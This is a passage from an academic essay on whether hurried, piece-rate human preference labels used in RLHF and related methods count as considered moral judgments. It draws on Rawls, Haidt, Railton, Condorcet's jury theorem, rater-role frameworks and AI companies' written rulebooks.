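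Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, takes a more favourable view. Brophy thinks that the training of language models already resembles the search for reflective equilibrium, and classes the human rankings used in RLHF as considered judgments. In Brophy's view, the raw text a model first learns from contains unfiltered moral reactions, which human feedback helps to filter. But Brophy also says that the filter should exclude judgments that arise from haste, duress or self-interest. The rankings therefore count as considered judgments only if labelling work keeps these influences out, and a scheme that halves a rater's pay for running over time gives the rater a financial reason to rush.

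A better defence starts from Brophy's remark that designers carry out the genuine reflection in AI development. Perhaps raters need only judge cases, while the company's staff compare those judgments with principles and revise the instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a similar proposal, in which a philosopher uses the public's judgments about particular cases but does the theorizing alone. This is attractive because the public's judgments are independent of the philosopher's principles.

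This defence answers the complaint that raters never get to revise anything. It also makes the seventh condition matter more, because judgments that raters derive from the company's rulebook are not independent of the company's principles. The staff would still need judgments that raters had a fair opportunity to make.

A company also can't make up for poor conditions by collecting more labels. Rawls thought that numbers help, because individual predilections tend to cancel out across many people and cases. But he added that nobody would have much confidence in principles drawn from the judgments of people under strong emotional or physical duress. The same reasoning applies to a timer, though a timer is much milder than duress. Combining labels may cancel out the errors of a sentimental rater and a severe one, but it won't remove errors that come from giving both raters only ninety seconds.

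Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, relied on numbers in this way when they trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments of everyday situations. Delphi predicted 92.8 per cent of unseen judgments correctly. They trace the approach to Rawls's 1951 article, which they summarize as a proposal to find patterns in ethics by "crowdsourcing moral opinions". Their summary omits the competent judge and the conditions on judgment, which take up much of the article. A reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objects that the average human judgment is a poor substitute for a system of ethics, because ethical evaluation is open-ended and proceeds by debate. Delphi's accuracy score measures how well it predicted what crowdworkers would say, not whether they had thought about it.

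### Objections to using Rawls's standard

Much everyday moral judgment would fail Rawls's seven conditions too. If the father asks a night nurse whether his son has forgiven him, the nurse has a few seconds to answer, can't ring the brother, and may face a complaint if the answer turns out badly. Whatever the nurse decides will not be a considered judgment in the 1951 sense, but few people would call it worthless. Verdicts on the invented cases discussed in philosophy seminars would also fail, because Rawls excluded hypothetical cases.

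The sixth condition is particularly demanding because, as Alican (2017) points out in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, it makes near-unanimity part of the definition of a considered judgment. Alican concludes that the procedure may mostly justify what people already widely accept. AI companies' labels on contested moral questions would then never count as considered judgments, no matter who produced them or how.

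Several of the failures would also persist under much better working conditions. A lawyer given the father's case at $400 an hour with no time limit would still not hear the brother's side, the request may still be invented, and other lawyers may still disagree. It would be unfair to blame piecework for any of this. Piecework does mean that workers lose money by thinking longer, and scoring gives them a reason to guess the expected answer. Their uncertainty is hidden because of the form's design, which a company could largely fix by adding a "can't decide" button and keeping those answers, without paying anyone more.

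Some philosophers reject filtering judgments in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics of the confidence requirement argue that it could make distortion worse. Someone with far-right commitments may feel only a hesitant pull towards equality, and the filter would remove that hesitant judgment and keep the confident ones. David Lewis was willing to start from opinions of every kind, and *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that we don't need to preselect considered judgments at all. If these philosophers are right, it matters less that a label began as a snap judgment.

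But this permissive view is plausible only because somebody will later test a hasty opinion against principles and other cases, and drop it if it fails. A preference label usually goes straight into training. Unless the company's staff test them, the labels get neither the filter that Rawls wanted nor the later scrutiny that his critics rely on.

A more radical objection is that considered judgments have no special authority. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so a coherent set of beliefs might still be fiction. Peter Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, argues that philosophers should not test moral theories by reflective equilibrium because of the role that heuristics, or mental shortcuts, play in moral judgment. In other work that year, he traced some common moral intuitions to emotional responses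 that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. Careful thought may not remove such influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a study in which professional philosophers' judgments varied with the order and framing of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

Defenders of Rawls reply that the authority comes from the process of revision, not from the judgments people start with, and that a person who finds Singer's explanation convincing can use it to correct their intuitions. Even if this reply fails, Singer and Brandt's objection does little to support the labels, because it gives companies a reason to distrust considered judgments as well as hurried ones. If shortcuts distort judgments that people make calmly and with time to spare, there is no reason to expect better from judgments they make in ninety seconds.

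A judgment can fail to meet Rawls's definition and still be correct, and this is the objection that does help the labels. Rawls chose most of his conditions because they pick out the judgments *most likely* to be right, but many other judgments can be right too. The rater who chooses B in two seconds may have thought about honesty and death for years, and may only be applying an old conclusion to this family. If most raters who choose quickly would choose the same answer after an hour's thought, a company loses little by not paying for the hour.

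## The view that quick judgments are good enough

The researchers who developed RLHF wanted judgments that people could make quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify", and tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people choose between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds per choice on average. They could also call two clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them.

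The method worked well. On most of the robot tasks, people's choices were only slightly less useful than choices from a program that knew the true score. Christiano and colleagues expected mistakes, so they designed their reward model on the assumption that people answered at random one time in ten.

Five years later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied similar reasoning to words with moral content. Their project at Anthropic, which produced HH-RLHF, expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are complex and "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". The researchers therefore didn't define "helpful" or "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return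 as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

The crowdworkers were told that "lying isn't helpful", but a worker judging the case of the dying father would still have had to decide whether that applies to a lie the user wants to tell someone else.

This is a practical case for using quick judgments, but it doesn't show that quick *moral* judgments are good. A rater can see in the clip whether a robot has landed a backflip, but much of what makes the message to the father right or wrong is not on the screen. Defenders of quick labels have to draw on psychology and the mathematics of voting for the rest of their case.

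### Moral judgment is usually quick

Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* that people make most moral judgments instantly and find their reasons later. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They then mention inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story rules these out, and often end up saying they can't explain why but just know it's wrong.

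Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is conscious, takes effort and happens in steps. In Haidt's "social intuitionist" model, intuition normally produces the judgment, and reasoning follows when somebody asks for a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

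If this view is right, paying raters to think for longer mostly produces better defences of choices they have already made. A rater who prefers answer A within ten seconds might spend another eight minutes writing a persuasive paragraph about mercy and then choose A. Haidt cites research in which people's impressions of someone after five seconds were almost identical to those they formed after much longer observation. He also suspects that interviews in which psychologists challenge every answer make moral judgment unnaturally reasoned. On that view, a slow label with a written justification could be a less accurate record of what the rater believes than a quick one.

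But Haidt stresses that the model describes how people judge, not how they ought to, and cites evidence that following moral intuitions often leads to bad results in public policy and public health. The model offers some reassurance to a company that wants to know what people feel about the father's message, but much less to one that wants to know what its chatbot should do.

The model also allows for private reflection, mainly where the first intuition is weak or where intuitions conflict. They conflict in the father's case, since a rater may pity a dying man and also dislike inventing a message from the brother. Haidt describes how someone reflecting privately can imagine another person's position and have a new intuition that contradicts the first. A rater who has been picturing the father in bed might then picture the brother at the funeral, hearing about a message he never sent. The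 new intuition may come instantly, but only once the rater imagines the brother, so a few more minutes could change the label even if the rater never constructs an argument.

Haidt thinks such private changes of mind are rare, and that reasoning changes judgments mostly when people talk to one another. A rater working alone against a timer has no such conversations.

### Intuition as a trained skill

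A more ambitious defence holds that quick judgments can be good because experience has trained them. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, draws on neuroscience to describe the emotional system as a flexible learning system that keeps updating a person's sense of what is good or bad in a situation. This account challenges the picture of moral intuitions as automatic, "button-pushing" reactions. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, compares this kind of learning with expertise in chess. After years of practice, experts see certain moves as good and don't consider the bad ones that tempt weaker players.

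Railton's own example, as Greene retells it, is a fictional defence attorney in a murder trial. She has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, so she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Railton also defends the people who condemned Julie and Mark, on the grounds that the siblings recklessly risked their relationship and people may have sensed the danger without being able to say what it was.

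*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* leaves room for defending quick judgments. In it, Rawls distinguishes intuitive judgments from impulsive ones, and remarks that a considered judgment states a felt preference without giving reasons for it. A fifty-year-old rater has probably seen what follows from lies, apologies and silences in several families. That rater's immediate dislike of a response may draw on more relevant knowledge than an hour's reasoning by someone who has never sat with a dying relative.

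Railton defends intuition, though, not speed. The attorney wins after what Greene calls an extended dialogue between her conscious reasoning and her gut feelings. Blumenthal-Barby's *In Defense of Intuition* reports on a 2016 lecture by Railton and concludes from it that people should pay more attention to moral intuitions but not accept them blindly or use them for quick answers.

Intuition also has to be trained well, which Greene says requires a representative range of cases and feedback that matches the values we want the intuition to serve. Someone learning to fish, for example, needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching. Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, likewise ties expert intuition to long experience and an awareness of how good each performance was.

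Raters see plenty of cases but get little of this feedback. Coyne describes two main ways designers can check labels, by comparing them with gold labels or with other raters' labels. A rater who hears the result learns whether a label matched, but not whether the brother found out about the message or the father died comforted. After 10,000 comparisons, a rater may have developed an excellent intuition for what reviewers approve of, but that intuition is only as morally sound as the reviewers' own judgment.

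The better training probably comes from raters' lives outside the job, where people see some of the consequences of what they say. This suggests trusting quick labels more on some moral questions than on others. Greene thinks moral intuitions are reasonably reliable about the give-and-take of everyday life within a group but unreliable on controversies between groups, because each group's training may reinforce its own side. The father's case is closer to everyday life than a question about abortion or immigration. Even so, raters' experience is with single lies between people who know each other, whereas a chatbot's way of answering will reach everyone who makes a similar request.

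*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton, argues that sophisticated learning isn't enough to justify relying on moral intuitions, and that philosophers who appeal to them should give some reason to think they are trustworthy. A company that relied on its raters' intuitions would have difficulty giving such a reason, because the fifty-year-old rater and a colleague who has never faced anything similar produce the same kind of label, and the dataset seldom records which of them had the relevant experience.

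### Adding up rough judgments

The wisdom-of-the-crowd argument can hold even if no single rater is especially reliable. It rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem's assumptions: a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

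For 11 raters, a majority means at least six, so

P(majority right) = the sum, for k = 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 11 raters are right. The rest of each term is the probability that those k are right and the others wrong. The table gives the results for raters who are slightly better and slightly worse than a coin toss.

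| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The first column of results shows why the argument is attractive. A company could buy hasty labels from raters who are only slightly better than chance and still get majority verdicts that are nearly always right. The last column shows that if raters are slightly worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. This would happen if haste lowered raters' accuracy from 60 to 45 per cent on some kind of moral question.

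Raters are independent if knowing whether one was right doesn't help you predict whether another was. Voters who never speak to each other can still fail this test if something affects all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts, and distractions such as noise or heat. A timer that every rater works under may be another example.

Suppose two-thirds of the items are easy, and each rater gets them right 80 per cent of the time. The other third are misleading, such as a letter that seems kind until the second reading, and each rater gets them right only 20 per cent of the time. Each rater is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 11 is right about 66 per cent of the time, instead of the 75 per cent it would reach if raters had the same 60 per cent chance on every item. Adding more raters cannot raise this above 67 per cent, because a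 larger group gets the misleading items wrong more reliably.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, which many people doubt for moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the answer need not be independent of all human opinion, since a standard that society had already settled on would be enough. It describes ambiguous questions as a more practical problem. If a company doesn't say whether raters should choose the morally better answer or the one that most users would want, it is unclear what being right 60 per cent of the time means. Coyne adds that Condorcet's reasoning may suit objective facts, but that for community standards the spread of opinion is itself the fact to estimate. A 70–30 split on the father's message would then be the result, and recording only that A won would discard most of that information.

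*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that researchers have already considered the theorem as a reason to let the people affected by AI, rather than ethics experts, decide how it should behave. The paper mentions the same limits, which arise when independence, competence or a shared truth is in doubt.

### Pooling without a vote

Many preference datasets have no majority to count. *ResponseRank* describes comparisons that appear only once as typical of large-scale RLHF. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two opinions on each pair, so it could use only a small part of one dataset in which most comparisons had only one labeller.

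The pooling happens inside the reward model instead. One rater judges the father's case, another judges a request for a false job reference, and a third judges a request to tell a child that a dead pet has gone to live on a farm. All three labels adjust the same parameters. If the reward model treats the requests as similar, one rater's excessive severity can partly cancel another's sentimentality, even though they saw different items. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, because the raters answered different questions and the labels that affect each case depend on which requests the reward model treats as similar. If it groups the father's message with other warm letters rather than with other lies, the labels that affect his case come from raters who were judging letters.

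Bai and colleagues have some evidence that pooling helps. Anthropic's researchers agreed with individual crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of choices, when chance would give 50. Yet the largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if individual mistakes had partly cancelled out. But the difference was small, the test used about 320 comparisons, and the model had also learned from other text before training on these labels. Agreement with the researchers also doesn't establish that a judgment is morally right.

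Asking several people about the same pair seems to add useful information. Using MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per comparison, *ResponseRank* found that a reward model did better when its training also used how strongly the four raters agreed. It scored three points higher than an ordinary reward model on a separate benchmark, and could match that model's score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. This does not necessarily save labour, since four people had to label each pair.

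The crowd can also be small. When Bai and colleagues reviewed the workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations with the model were. They expected people who wrote well to judge well too. With so few people, one worker's settled view of white lies could noticeably shift the whole dataset.

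### Whether a rushed label expresses an intuition

Haidt and Railton both discuss people who know what they are reacting to. Everyone who condemned Julie and Mark had heard the whole story. The contractors who compared robot clips could watch both clips in full. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand the situation even in very short clips, and that with longer clips, the time they took rose roughly in line with clip length.

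A rater can only judge what they have read, and a timer may not leave enough time to read both answers. At 250 words a minute, a rater who has 90 seconds for two 500-word answers can read 375 of the 1,000 words. Suppose the last paragraph of answer A promises a father that his son will visit on Sunday. A rater who doesn't get that far may choose A for its gentle opening, even if they have excellent moral intuitions and might have recoiled from the promise. The training procedure then treats the label as a judgment of the whole answer, although the rater was responding only to the first few paragraphs.

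Bai and colleagues report something similar from the Anthropic project, where crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. The researchers had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking. The workers probably hadn't tried the addresses, since it seems unlikely that they approved of invented ones.

One can therefore accept everything Haidt and Railton say about intuition and still doubt many hurried labels. Pooling the labels helps little, because if most raters skip the last paragraph, their labels contain almost no information about its content.

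The objection is much weaker when both answers are short enough to read in full within the time limit, since the label may then express a real intuition about both. A few more minutes' thought might still change that intuition, and psychologists have tested this by hurrying some people and giving others time.

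## The view that raters apply the company's rules

A third view is that the people who wrote the guidelines already made the moral decision, and the rater only applies it. Worries about haste assume that the rater makes the decision, but on this view the moral judgment to examine is the company's. Suppose a company has decided that its chatbot should not write messages in the name of someone who hasn't agreed to them. A rater who knows this can choose answer B for the dying father's child in ten seconds, without thinking about mercy or honesty.

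How well this view describes raters' work depends on what the company wants from them, which it often doesn't state. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority.

### Three roles for a rater

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to decide. A rater looking at the father's message should ask what the company would choose. If the designers later disagree with the label, they have no reason to keep it, because its only purpose was to reproduce their view.

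When a rater's verdict serves as evidence, it can give the designers a reason to change their minds. If 70 out of 100 people who have nursed dying relatives choose A, designers who favoured B should at least wonder what they have missed. The verdict may be evidence of a fact, such as which answer does less harm, or of what the community thinks.

In the authority role, it matters who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone rater has no such authority, and a group has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by it, which they seldom do explicitly.

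The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the father's case.

| Role | What to ask the rater | Whom to hire | How to check labels | What to do if 70 of 100 choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers do | Against gold labels or other raters | Record A and treat the rest as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, which answer does less harm? | People with relevant knowledge | Against other raters | Usually record A |
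| Evidence about the community | Which answer would most people think right? | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Neither | Keep the 70–30 split |
| Authority | Should the chatbot be able to write this message? | A random, representative sample | Neither | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent", because a panel can't represent the public if the company removes members for disagreeing with it. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, but Coyne allows an exception when the designers want raters to find the truth. An instruction to "use your best judgment" seems to fit this exception. The rater then obeys the company by thinking independently, so it matters again whether they had time to think.

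Coyne's advice on choosing a role depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are about. If there is a fact about whether the false message is wrong, raters can supply evidence of it. If reasonable people will always disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, Coyne thinks that only extension or authority is appropriate. Extension keeps responsibility with the company, but it leaves a decision that affects many families to a few designers.

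### What poor conditions damage in each role

If a rater is extending the company's judgments, poor conditions make the rater reproduce those judgments less accurately. Suppose the guidelines favour helping with personal letters but, two pages later, make an exception for invented statements attributed to real people. A rater with ninety seconds may remember only the general rule and choose A. The company can find this mistake by comparing the label with its own verdict, and can then overrule the label.

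Most of the objections drawn from Rawls are weaker if raters apply the company's rules. The rater doesn't need to hear from the brother, or even feel certain, to apply a rule correctly. If the company's staff spent an afternoon on cases like this one, a rater can pass on their considered judgment in a ten-second label. Paying the rater $400 an hour would not make that judgment any more considered if the staff had spent only five minutes on it.

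If raters are supplying evidence about which answer is better, haste weakens each label. When a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time chooses B over A, the odds that B is better rise from even to 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. If haste has cut the rater's accuracy to 60 per cent, they rise only to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. It would take between three and four hurried raters, all choosing B independently, to provide as much evidence as the careful one. At 50 per cent accuracy, labels provide no evidence, however many are collected.

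Haste does less damage if the company only wants to know how people react to the message, since a quick reaction may be what it is looking for. Who the raters are matters more. People who can accept $15 an hour and long unpaid waits are not a cross-section of the public, so the public may not split 70–30 as they do.

Raters acting as representatives could also decide quickly without losing their authority, just as a citizen's vote counts even after only ten seconds' thought. But a pool that vendors recruit through job advertisements has a poor claim to represent anyone. A rater who may lose work over an unexpected verdict is not free to judge as they think right. The Google raters who spoke to Bloomberg didn't know where their ratings went, so they could hardly have agreed to decide anything on the public's behalf.

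### How companies hold raters to their rules

Coyne found all three roles in a survey of landmark papers. Ouyang's OpenAI project is the clearest case of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They scored applicants on agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with 75 per cent as a soft cut-off. They also answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. In an earlier project, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave raters about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.

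Coyne classes Anthropic's HH-RLHF project as evidence because it left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless". The classification is less convincing for a 2022 DeepMind project in which raters checked answers against rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Whether an answer breaks that rule may be a matter of fact, but DeepMind chose the rule. As an example of authority, Coyne cites "jury learning", in which a jury of raters determines whether a comment is toxic, but the developer still decides which groups are on the jury and in what proportions.

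Guidelines, gold labels and agreement scores all push raters towards extension, whatever the company intended. Gold labels do so most directly, since raters pass by matching the company's labels. Agreement scores do so less directly, since a rater who has to match colleagues must guess what they will choose, and the guidelines they all share are the best clue.

Selection strengthens the effect. If 70 of 100 raters favour A in the father's case, the gold label is B, and the vendor drops everyone who gets such items wrong, the 30 who remain all agree. Someone who saw only their labels might conclude that the question was easy.

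*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* offers some evidence of how raters respond to this pressure. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were sorting tweets about women into hate speech and other speech. Some of the interview questions came from earlier research by the sociologist Miceli and colleagues, which asked who decides how to classify each piece of data and at what stage they decide.

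Most of the nine workers deferred to whoever was paying. One said that he would use his own idea of hate speech if the task gave no definition, but would follow a definition if it gave one. Another said that the people who post tasks are "not looking for my opinion". A third followed rules she disagreed with. They deferred mainly because whoever posts a task can refuse to pay for it. One man with more than four years on the platform felt secure enough to use his own judgment. Nine interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are. The workers were sorting tweets rather than comparing chatbot answers, but they faced a similar choice between their own judgment and that of the person paying.

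Workers who want to follow the rules can still misapply them. In a separate part of the study, 109 workers first labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled 15 others under guidelines that divided hate speech into five defined types. Under the guidelines, the share of tweets labelled hate speech rose from 29 to 45 per cent among left-leaning workers and from 42 to 68 per cent among right-leaning workers. The researchers' own expert labels marked 36 per cent of the whole collection as hate speech.

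With the longer guidelines, workers flagged more of the tweets that the experts considered hateful, but also more that the experts did not. Right-leaning workers' agreement with the experts fell from 63 to 54 per cent, while left-leaning workers' agreement stayed at about 70 per cent. All the workers did the two versions in the same order, and a form with five ways to say yes and one to say no may encourage yes answers. Still, the results suggest that a change in guidelines can alter many moral labels without bringing them closer to what the designers think.

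Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that workers who cared more about acting on their principles agreed less with the experts (a rank correlation of −0.61). They suggest that matching the experts required workers to suppress their own values. Another possible explanation is that workers who cared more about acting on their principles were just more cautious, since they also flagged more tweets. By contrast, workers who identified more strongly with moral values, a related trait, agreed more with the experts.

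Coyne warns that companies may present labels as the public's independent verdict while controlling them through guidelines and selection. The raters then seem to share the blame for a harmful answer. If a company trained its chatbot to write the false message and explained that "people preferred it", a critic should ask what the company had told those people to prefer.

### Moral reasons that the form leaves out

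Even detailed categories don't stop raters from making moral judgments of their own. *Just a Strange Pic*, a study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues presented at the 2025 AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), examined what raters write when they can answer in their own words. The researchers recruited 637 people through Prolific, balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Each image came with its prompt, which someone had written to provoke unsafe output.

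Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. They could choose reasons from a list that included bias, violence and sexual content, and add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, on about 17 per cent of the ratings, and a third of the raters wrote none.

Many comments gave reasons that the categories didn't cover. Raters wrote about fear, sadness and disgust, and about people who might relive a trauma. Although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image, some condemned the prompt instead, and one found a picture harmless but added that "the prompt definitely is" harmful. Some raters counted distorted faces as harm, though the designers had treated image quality separately. For one image whose prompt contained a racial slur, every Black rater judged the picture safe and every other rater judged it unsafe, a split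 that a majority vote would have hidden.

Wang and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4o to measure how often raters expressed six kinds of moral concern, including care, equality and purity. It detected at least one in 24 per cent of the raters' comments, compared with 7 per cent of the prompts and none of the task instructions. Comments that expressed care, equality or purity were associated with higher harm ratings, and those that expressed care or purity were also associated with slightly more disagreement.

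These percentages are rough. In a test on Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled, GPT-4o missed more than half of the examples of every kind of concern and wrongly flagged others. Commenting was also optional. Twenty-four per cent of the comments is about 1,300, out of some 32,000 ratings, and the study can't show what the raters who didn't comment were thinking.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that guidelines influence raters' moral judgments, but their design can't test this because they gave everyone the same guidelines. The hate-speech experiment comes closer, because its guidelines changed partway through. The comments do show that at least some raters reason morally without being asked. A company that wants only its own rules applied can treat those reasons as noise, but if it wants evidence from its raters, it would be discarding some of the best it has.

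### From raters to written principles

Since 2022, companies have moved some moral decisions further from raters by having AI models produce the labels. Anthropic introduced an influential version, constitutional AI, that year. People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model applies them to another model's answers. If the constitution includes a principle against putting words in people's mouths, the model should prefer B in the father's case. That preference can then train the chatbot just as a rater's would.

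Coyne points out that such principles are usually more specific than an instruction to raters to avoid harm, so they contain more of the designers' own preferences. But the model still has to interpret them. For instance, it has to decide whether a loving fiction counts as putting words in the brother's mouth, and its understanding of those words comes from the vast amount of human writing it trained on. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, so the public has a say in the rules without having to label thousands of answers.

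According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, the company's rulebook, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The company also takes public feedback. The staff involved have time to argue over a case and revise a rule, so they have a much better opportunity for considered judgment than a rater on a timer, though they may not use it well.

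In the March account, the father's case seems to favour A. OpenAI lets users override most of the Spec's rules, keeping firm limits for dangers such as catastrophic or physical harm. In one of its examples, OpenAI approves of a model writing a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify it ethically. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to tell white lies that flatter the user and work against the user's interests, but in the father's case the user would be the one lying.

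OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

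*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that applies directly to the case of the father. Under this passage, the model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and help them reflect, but should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. The chatbot might therefore mention that the brother could hear about the message at the funeral, then leave the choice to the user. Answer A writes the message without a warning and answer B refuses to write it, so a rater trying to apply the new Spec would have to decide which failure is worse.

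Anthropic still uses a constitution. Mowshowitz reads it as emphasizing character and virtue, and the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. A gold label is probably harder to derive from a description of good character than from rules, since two people of good character might disagree about the father.

The public can therefore learn much more about the rules than about the labels. OpenAI's March account says that the Spec is not a full description of how the company trains its models. The account doesn't mention raters or give figures for how many moral comparisons people still make and how many are now made by AI models. Outsiders also can't tell whether the people making these comparisons work from the Spec or from separate guidelines. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so reading the Spec can't show how much influence the remaining human labels have.

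### Where the rules run out

The weakness of the view that raters only apply rules is that rules don't cover every case. OpenAI concedes this when it compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs something like case law to fill the gaps. It notes that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". If no rule settles a comparison that reaches a rater, the rater has to make a ruling.

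The hate-speech worker who felt secure enough to take his own view leaned towards flagging anything that might make somebody uncomfortable. Another said his mood, or something he had read that day, could change his answer, and on one borderline tweet he wanted a third option that the form didn't have. In cases like these, the label depended at least partly on the worker's own values or mood.

The rules are most likely to have gaps in hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach what to do when the decision is difficult. If that is right, the rulebook gives the most guidance on easy cases, where raters need it least. A company could ask raters to pass unclear cases to its staff, who would decide them and improve the rules. One of the interviewed workers preferred to ask for clearer guidelines, partly because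 she had seen work rejected when the guidelines were vague. But raters paid by the task lose pay when they stop to ask, so they have a reason to guess instead.

AI feedback removes the timer but may not remove its effects. Suppose hurried raters tended to choose the warmer of two answers because they hadn't read far enough to notice the lie. A model trained on their labels may learn that warm answers are good. If the company then asks that model which answer to the father's child is more caring, it may choose A because it is warmer, and make the same mistake in a million similar comparisons. Asking the model repeatedly would not cancel out the error the way asking many independent people might.

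It is unclear how often this happens. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, but a benchmark based on what people prefer at first sight would reward the same mistake. Specific principles help somewhat, because a model that has to check whether the brother really said the words is less likely to be swayed by warmth. If the principle is only to choose the more caring answer, the model has to rely on whatever it learned from the earlier labels.

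## Whether haste changes moral judgments

Psychologists have compared quick and reflective moral judgments in well over a hundred studies, which offer some evidence about whether raters would choose differently with more time. Nearly all the studies use short, invented dilemmas about life and death, so their results may not fully apply to people who compare chatbot answers.

### Dilemmas about sacrifice

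The standard test is the sacrificial dilemma, in which the only way to save several people is to harm one. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless somebody diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five. Psychologists call a judgment in favour of saving more people utilitarian (outcome-based) and a judgment against doing the harm deontological (rule-based).

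According to Greene's dual-process theory, rule-based verdicts come from quick emotional reactions, while outcome-based verdicts come from slower reasoning that can override those reactions. The thought of pushing a man to his death causes immediate revulsion, and few people override it. The theory predicts that people who must answer quickly will give more rule-based verdicts than people who have time to think.

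If Haidt is right that reasoning mostly justifies a verdict people have already reached, extra time should make little difference. Gürçay and Baron hold that both responses come to mind at once and compete, so the outcome depends on the person and the dilemma rather than on which response comes first.

In the case of the dying father, Greene's theory seems to imply that a timer would make raters more likely to choose answer B, which respects the rule against deceiving people, over answer A, which might give him a more peaceful death. But a rater's first reaction may well be pity, which favours A. It isn't obvious which answer is intuitive here, or in many of the requests that chatbots receive.

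Experimenters test the prediction by randomly assigning people to different conditions. They may give one group a short time limit and make another wait before answering. Or they may have one group memorize digits while judging, so that it has less attention for the judgment.

The early studies were small. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments by Suter and Hertwig, with 67 and 80 participants. Quick answers were more often rule-based, but only in dilemmas like the footbridge case. When Greene and colleagues gave 82 people a distracting digit task, the task slowed their outcome-based verdicts by about three-quarters of a second but did not change how many people gave them.

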